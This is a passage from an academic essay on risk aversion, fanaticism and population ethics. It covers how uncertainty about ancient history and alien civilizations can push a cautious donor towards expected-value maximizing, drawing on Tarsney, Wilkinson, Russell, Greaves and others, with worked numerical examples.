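Kowalczyk and Venkatesh used the example to show an odd implication of risk-weighted theories. Suppose that delaying our extinction would give us an even chance of being able to prevent civilization on the other planet. Given the planets' shared fates, delay scores −15.5 and immediate extinction −2. A donor who rejects the gamble on every planet should therefore give up her chance to prevent the gamble on the other planet.

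### How background uncertainty creates dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2020) found a much more general way that uncertainty about the rest of the universe constrains attitudes to risk. He has since returned to the subject in *Expected Value, to a Point*, in *Noûs*. His argument rests on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose a dominated option, and Buchak's theory never recommends one.

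Suppose you can either do nothing or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Considered alone, neither option dominates, because the gamble gives a better chance of saving two lives but doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a death.

Suppose you care about the total value of the universe but don't know how much value it already contains, which we can call the background. For any level of total value *x*, the gamble raises the total to at least *x* if the background is no more than two units short of *x* and you win. It lowers the total below *x* if the background is at least *x* but exceeds it by less than one unit, and you lose. Since winning and losing are equally likely, we need only compare the probabilities that the background lies in each range. The range where winning helps is twice as wide, so the gamble improves your chance of reaching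 *x* unless the probability density (probability per unit of value) is, on average, at least twice as high in the other range.

If the density never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch of three units, this holds for every *x*, and the gamble dominates doing nothing. Anyone whose attitude to risk respects dominance must then take the gamble, however cautious she is. For the gamble to dominate, the background must be spread widely enough and have heavy tails, meaning that its density does not fall too steeply at the extremes. A normal distribution's tails are not heavy enough, because far enough out its density drops by an arbitrarily large factor over a stretch of any fixed length.

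Under Tarsney's general theorem, an option dominates if the ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses is greater than the largest factor by which the background's probability density changes over the full range of possible payoffs. As the background becomes more spread out, that factor approaches 1, so dominance agrees more closely with expected value.

When the stakes are modest, dominance nearly agrees with expected value even without much background uncertainty. Tarsney considers a heavy-tailed background with a 95 percent chance of lying within 500 lives of its average. A gamble with a 50 percent chance of causing one death has positive expected value if its chance of saving two lives is above 25 percent, and it becomes dominant at about 25.2 percent. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead, its expected value is positive at any chance above 0.025 percent, but dominance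 requires about 0.3 percent, twelve times as much.

A long shot cannot dominate a sure thing if its probability is below a certain minimum, however large the possible gain. That minimum is roughly the value of the sure thing divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. Suppose we can either save 100 lives for certain or reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a billion, with 10^52 future lives at stake. Reducing the risk will probably dominate if the middle half of the background is much wider than 10^11 lives. If we could reduce the risk by only 10^−30, the expected gain would still be 10^22 lives, but the middle half of the background would have to be wider than 10^32 lives for reducing the risk to dominate. Someone with less uncertainty than that could rationally choose to save the 100 lives.

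Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the universe has the heavy tails his theorem requires, since nobody knows of an upper limit on the universe's size. One prior that cosmologists use for the curvature of space implies a probability density for its volume, *V*, that falls in proportion to *V*^(−5/3), a much heavier tail than the theorem needs. If bigger universes contain more beings with welfare, and their average welfare could be either positive or negative, then total welfare should have heavy tails too. Even someone who doubts this model should give it some probability, and a mixture of distributions has tails as heavy as the heaviest among them. The possibility of an infinite universe is a more serious difficulty, because there is no agreed way to compare infinite totals. Tarsney largely sets it aside, noting that it is at least as much of a problem for expected value.

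### Does this overturn Pettigrew's verdict?

Tarsney wrote before Pettigrew, and Pettigrew's model leaves out uncertainty about the rest of the universe, so applying Tarsney's theorem to that model is an inference. Compared with doing nothing, a donation to the Happy Future Fund has expected gains about 100 times as large as its expected losses. The donation therefore dominates doing nothing if the density of the background never changes by more than a factor of 100 over a stretch of 2 × 10^19 units, which is the distance between the best and worst futures.

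If our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe follows the kind of heavy-tailed distribution in Tarsney's examples, and the middle half spans at least 6 × 10^18 units (about 60 percent of the value of one long happy future), then every risk attitude that respects dominance favours the Happy Future Fund over keeping the money, and keeping the money over the Quiet End Foundation. The Fund also dominates saving the hundred children. Our uncertainty is probably wide enough if there could easily be several distant civilizations, with good or bad lives, as large as the one Pettigrew imagines for us.

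Someone who thinks we are very likely alone may not be uncertain enough for dominance to hold, because most of her probability is concentrated around a single background total. But she can reject Pettigrew's verdict without dominance. Suppose she gives a 1 percent chance to the rest of the universe containing far more than 10^19 units of value, and otherwise thinks it contains none. Our long happy future is then no longer the best possible outcome, and with R(*p*) = *p*^1.5 its weight rises about fiftyfold, to ten times that of the miserable future. She should therefore give to the Happy Future Fund. With the same R, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. With R(*p*) = *p*² she would need about 1 percent, and with R(*p*) = *p*³ about 10 percent.

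So Pettigrew's verdict looks fragile for a moderately risk-averse donor who cares about the total value of the universe. This inference assumes that our fate is independent of everyone else's. If civilizations generally turn out well or badly for the same reasons, a miserable future for us is evidence of misery elsewhere, and the uncertainty weakens the verdict much less, as with the two planets that shared a fate. The argument also wouldn't persuade someone who is risk-averse about the difference she herself makes, because the aliens' welfare isn't part of that difference.

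Pettigrew's assumption that a happy future is a hundred times as likely as a miserable one matters even more in a large universe. Background uncertainty brings cautious people closer to maximizing expected value, whichever option that favours. If the miserable future were sufficiently more likely than the happy one, the same reasoning would make the Quiet End Foundation dominant, and even people who love risk would have to prefer it.

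## Can history and aliens be kept out of the decision, and at what cost?

If we judge outcomes by adding up lives, the Egyptians and the aliens don't affect choices between outcomes that are certain, but they can still affect the choices of someone who is risk-averse. To exclude them completely, she would have to accept separability for options, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when the same unaffected lives are added to both, even if we are uncertain how those lives went. Wilkinson argues that this principle supports fanaticism.

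### The Egyptology argument for fanaticism

Suppose we can choose between two gambles, X and Y, whose results depend on which of three states the world is in. We don't know how much value ancient Egypt contained, and that also depends on the state. The table gives illustrative numbers for Wilkinson's example.

| | State 1 (98%) | State 2 (1%) | State 3 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
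| Y | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Ancient Egypt | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| X plus Egypt | 1,000,100 | 0 | 0 |
| Y plus Egypt | 100 | 100 | 0 |

X stochastically dominates Y, since it gives a much better chance of a much larger amount. By separability, X plus Egypt must also be better than Y plus Egypt. So a 98 percent chance of 1,000,100 units is better than a 99 percent chance of 100.

Few people would object to that trade, but the same reasoning lets us keep lowering the probability, one percentage point at a time. X would dominate Y with any prize above 100, so each step only has to offer slightly more than double the previous amount. If we start from 100 units for certain, 99 steps bring us to a 1 percent chance of about 6 × 10^31 units. If betterness is transitive, this gamble is better than the original 100. With smaller steps, we can reach any probability above zero, which gives us fanaticism. Someone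 who rejects fanaticism must refuse the trade at some step, and at that step Egypt affects how she ranks her options.

Russell (2021) notes in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that, on one of Nick Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in space, lowering existential risk by one in 10^24 would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives, although it would almost certainly achieve nothing.

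### Two games and one coin

Russell objects that the argument's premises contradict each other. A simple version of the objection uses the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. We also flip a separate coin. Gamble H lets us play the game if the coin lands heads and pays nothing if it lands tails, while gamble T does the reverse. The two gambles offer the same chances of the same amounts, so they are equally good.

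Suppose the value of ancient Egypt depends on gamble H, with the same coin and game. If we choose H too, the total is twice the winnings on heads and nothing on tails. If we choose T, exactly one of the two gambles pays out, whichever way the coin lands.

| Total value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H plus Egypt | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| T plus Egypt | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |

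T plus Egypt stochastically dominates H plus Egypt, because it replaces a one-half chance of nothing with a one-half chance of 2 units. But H and T were equally good without Egypt, so separability requires them to be equally good with it. If there is no limit to how much value the world could contain, nobody can consistently accept both separability for options and stochastic dominance.

### Wilkinson's repair

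Both the argument and the objection assume that how well life went in ancient Egypt is correlated with the outcome of our gamble. Wilkinson therefore limits separability to backgrounds that are independent of our options, as the real Egypt presumably is. This avoids the contradiction but also blocks the original argument for fanaticism, so he gives another.

A one-in-a-million chance of a billion units has ten times the expected value of 100 units for certain. Suppose there is also an ancient Egypt whose value is independent of our choice. If our uncertainty about that value is wide enough and has heavy tails, the long shot plus Egypt dominates the certain gain plus Egypt, for the reason Tarsney found. Separability implies that Egypt can't affect which option is better, so the long shot must also be better on its own.

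Tarsney's conclusion was more modest. It depended on how uncertain we really are about the universe, so a cautious person could still refuse some long shots. Wilkinson only needs us to be able to imagine being uncertain about ancient Egypt, so he can make the probability as small as he likes. His argument also works for any two options with different expected values, so it rules out nearly all risk aversion. On Pettigrew's numbers, it would require everyone to prefer the Happy Future Fund.

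Wilkinson (2023) concludes in *How to neglect the long term* that, if we also assume it doesn't matter who has which life, a chance of one in a thousand or less of a large enough improvement to enough future lives is better than a certain benefit to everyone alive today. This still holds when the better future has a larger population, as it would if we prevented extinction, if we further assume that adding a very happy person doesn't make the world worse. Whether we actually have such a chance is an empirical question.

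Wilkinson accepts separability only for backgrounds that are independent of our choice. He defends this limit, which may seem arbitrary, by arguing that if Egypt is independent of our choice, we face the same two options however Egypt turned out, with the same amount added to every outcome. If one option is better in each of these cases, he argues, it should be better overall. Russell considered a different limit, to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes, but Wilkinson points out that our decisions could then still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

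Wilkinson cannot rely on the more familiar sure-thing principle, which says that an option is better overall if it is better however some open question turns out. Suppose there are two independent St Petersburg games. If fanaticism is true, we can set the prizes so that each game is better than any fixed amount. Whatever the first game pays will be a fixed amount, so the second game is better however the first turns out, and the sure-thing principle implies that it is better overall. By the same reasoning, the first game is better than the second, although they offer identical chances. Wilkinson's narrower principle does not apply here, because the pair of options left after the first game depends on its result.

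### The Indology objection

A risk-averse person can resist this argument by letting the known value of Egypt affect her choices, as someone with a square-root utility function does. But if she insists that adding a known amount to every outcome never changes which option is better, she faces the "Indology objection" from Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022).

Suppose she prefers 100 units for certain to the long shot, and would still prefer them whatever she learned about ancient India. As long as she is uncertain enough about India, the long shot dominates, so she should take it. She could spend years studying Indian history, knowing in advance that any finding would reverse her decision. But if she acts now on the preference she knows she would have later, she chooses a dominated option.

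Pettigrew's donor, with an exponent of 1.5, is in a similar position. A 1 percent chance that the rest of the universe contains far more value than our future leads her to support the Happy Future Fund, which she would reject if she knew what the rest contained. If an astronomer settled the question, she would certainly change her mind.

Exponential utility avoids the reversal, but it gives no ranking once the uncertainty is wide enough for the rejected long shot to dominate.

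So a cautious person must let known history affect her decisions, accept reversals of this kind, or give up stochastic dominance. Russell doesn't take a side on fanaticism and finds all the consistent views very strange.

### Counting only our causal future

An average utilitarian might simply leave out everyone she cannot affect. Under what Tarsney and Thomas call a causal domain restriction, she would maximize average welfare among those in the part of spacetime her actions can influence. This would exclude ancient Egypt and the unreachable galaxies by definition.

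The restriction causes trouble because people acting at different times leave out different lives. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, two average utilitarians, whom we'll call Alice and Ben, accept the restriction and know all the facts. Alice acts first and must create either a person with welfare 0 who will die before Ben acts, or a person with welfare −1 who will live afterwards. Ben then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. Alice's average includes everyone they create, but Ben's leaves out anyone who has already died.

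| Alice creates | Ben creates | Alice's average | Ben's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If Alice creates the person at 0, Ben will create one person at 6. If she creates the person at −1, he will create three people at 5, because the larger group does more to offset the bad life in his average. Alice prefers an average of 3.5 to one of 3, so she creates a life that is not worth living. Both would have preferred the result in the top row. Alice and Ben have the same moral theory, but they end up with the kind of result we might expect from people with conflicting goals.

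The restriction also weakens the reason for promoting good outcomes. An act might raise the average in our causal future while lowering it in the world as a whole, and it is hard to see why someone who wants to make the world better should favour such an act.

An average utilitarian who counts only lives in our causal future can leave out the ancient Egyptians, but must still count many lives that we will hardly affect. At least 10^12 wild mammals will live over the next century, and most of our choices will barely change how many of them live at each level of welfare. If their average welfare is 0 and they fare the same whether or not humanity survives, the earlier formula gives an exchange rate of about 400 between survival and present welfare, compared with 2 if they are left out.

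### Caring about the difference we make

A risk-averse person could instead look only at the difference she makes, comparing each outcome with what would have happened had she done nothing. The aliens' welfare then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, even if she has no idea what it is.

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, think that many donors reason this way. They imagine Evie, who has $1,000 to give and believes that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value. Her gift has perhaps a one in a trillion trillion chance of preventing extinction. Many people in her position would prefer to fund global health, and would explain this as risk aversion. But risk aversion about how well the world goes could just as easily favour reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Risk aversion explains their preference only if the risk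 they want to avoid is making no difference themselves.

This attitude can lead a donor to choose worse prospects for the world. In an example adapted from Greaves and colleagues, the value of the world depends on a fair coin flip and her choice.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |

Depending on a fair coin toss, option A leaves the world with 10 or 20 units and option B leaves it with 10 or 30, so B dominates. But A adds 10 units however the coin lands, while B adds nothing on heads and 30 on tails. A donor who ranks options by the expected square root of the difference she makes scores A at about 3.16 and B at about 2.74, so she chooses A.

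Groups of such donors can also do worse by their own standards of what is good. Rio and Renzo must each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing half a life. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and exactly one of the two would succeed. By the square-root rule, the safe project scores about 1.22 and the risky one scores 1. Both therefore choose the safe project and together do the equivalent of saving three lives, although they would have been certain to save four if both had chosen the risky one. Many donors like Evie could make the same mistake, since each might be almost certain to make no difference even if together they could make human survival much more likely.

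Greaves and colleagues conclude only that such preferences are not purely benevolent, and they leave open whether something else, such as the desire for a meaningful life, might justify them. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests sorting the outcomes first, then comparing each option's worst outcome with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and its best with the best. In the table above, A then adds 10 in both comparisons, while B adds 10 in one and 20 in the other, so B ranks higher.

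But after sorting, the aliens' welfare no longer cancels state by state, so uncertainty about it can again change the comparison. If the revised view respects dominance, enough of that uncertainty will push a cautious donor towards maximizing expected value, just as it did when she cared about the world's total.

### Averaging within generations

Grill's sum of averages, which averages welfare within each birth cohort and adds up the results, keeps past lives out of the decision but still counts distant contemporaries. It also gives survival more importance than one might expect from an averaging view. If humanity could last another billion years at welfare 2, survival adds two units for each of a billion yearly cohorts. With lifespans of a century, giving everyone now alive an extra unit raises the averages of about a hundred cohorts by one unit each. Survival therefore counts about 20 million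 times as much as the extra unit, the same ratio as under total utilitarianism.

Grill applies his view only to possible future lives with positive welfare, so using it to weigh survival against present welfare extends it. On settling space, the extended view would still differ greatly from total utilitarianism, because it gives weight to how long the future lasts but not to how many equally happy people are born in each period.

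The calculation also assumes that nobody else is being born. If each cohort includes a much larger number of aliens with welfare 3, our survival lowers the average every year, so on this view our extinction would be better. And it isn't clear which aliens belong in which cohort, because in special relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Tarsney and colleagues point out that either the ranking of populations must depend on how fast the observer is moving, or one frame of reference must be morally privileged.

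Grouping people by their morally significant relations instead of their birth dates would not produce separate groups. Tarsney and colleagues note that a chain of such relations may connect you to an ancient Egyptian even though you have no such relation to her yourself.

### Accepting the dependence

The remaining option is to accept that history and aliens matter, which seems easiest to defend in the case of risk. If ours is the only civilization that will ever exist, gambling with our survival puts almost everything of value at risk. If there are a thousand others, it may be reasonable to be less cautious, just as an investor can take more risk with a small part of her wealth than with all of it.

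Wilkinson objects that money can have diminishing value because we want it for other things, whereas an extra unit of moral value is always worth one unit. But a risk-averse total utilitarian can accept this. She counts every life equally but gives extra weight to the possibility that the universe as a whole goes badly, and the probability of that depends on the other civilizations. The argument is less appealing when the other lives ended thousands of years ago, though it applies equally to them.

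Someone who thinks that other lives affect the value of a future life needs a different defence. She can argue that an additive view has one of two unattractive implications, both of which average utilitarianism avoids. An additive view implies the Repugnant Conclusion if its critical level is zero or negative, and what Tarsney and Thomas call the Strong Sadistic Conclusion if its critical level is positive. The latter says that for any population of lives with negative welfare, however terrible, there is a worse population in which everyone's life is worth living.

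Much of this advantage disappears when we add people to an existing population. Tarsney and Thomas define Repugnant Addition as the claim that, for any population of excellent lives, there is some background population to which it would be better to add a population of lives barely worth living than to add the excellent lives. For example, the average utilitarian discussed earlier preferred adding ten trillion people at welfare 1 to adding ten billion at welfare 100.

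Strong Sadistic Addition is the claim that, for any population of terrible lives, adding them to some background population would be better than adding some population of lives worth living. For an average utilitarian, the background can be small. If ten people have welfare 10, adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 9, while adding two people at 1 lowers it to 8.5. With a background of 10^20 people at welfare 10, an average utilitarian should prefer adding a million people at −100 to adding a billion at 9.

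An additive view implies only one of the two original conclusions, while average utilitarianism implies both Repugnant Addition and Strong Sadistic Addition. An average utilitarian might reply that the two involve different background populations, at most one of which is real. But we don't know how well most lives in the universe have gone, so she can't say which conclusion her view commits her to in practice.

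Letting history and aliens affect our decisions also gives others a way to influence us. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in Andromeda is a total utilitarian. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with short, bland lives and send us proof. With so many lives near welfare 0 in the background, we would start choosing as total utilitarians do. If average welfare had been positive before, the animals would also have made the universe worse by our standards, and the Andromedans would have created them only because we hold those standards. Tarsney and Thomas do not give this objection much weight, since nearly every agent can be exploited in some way.
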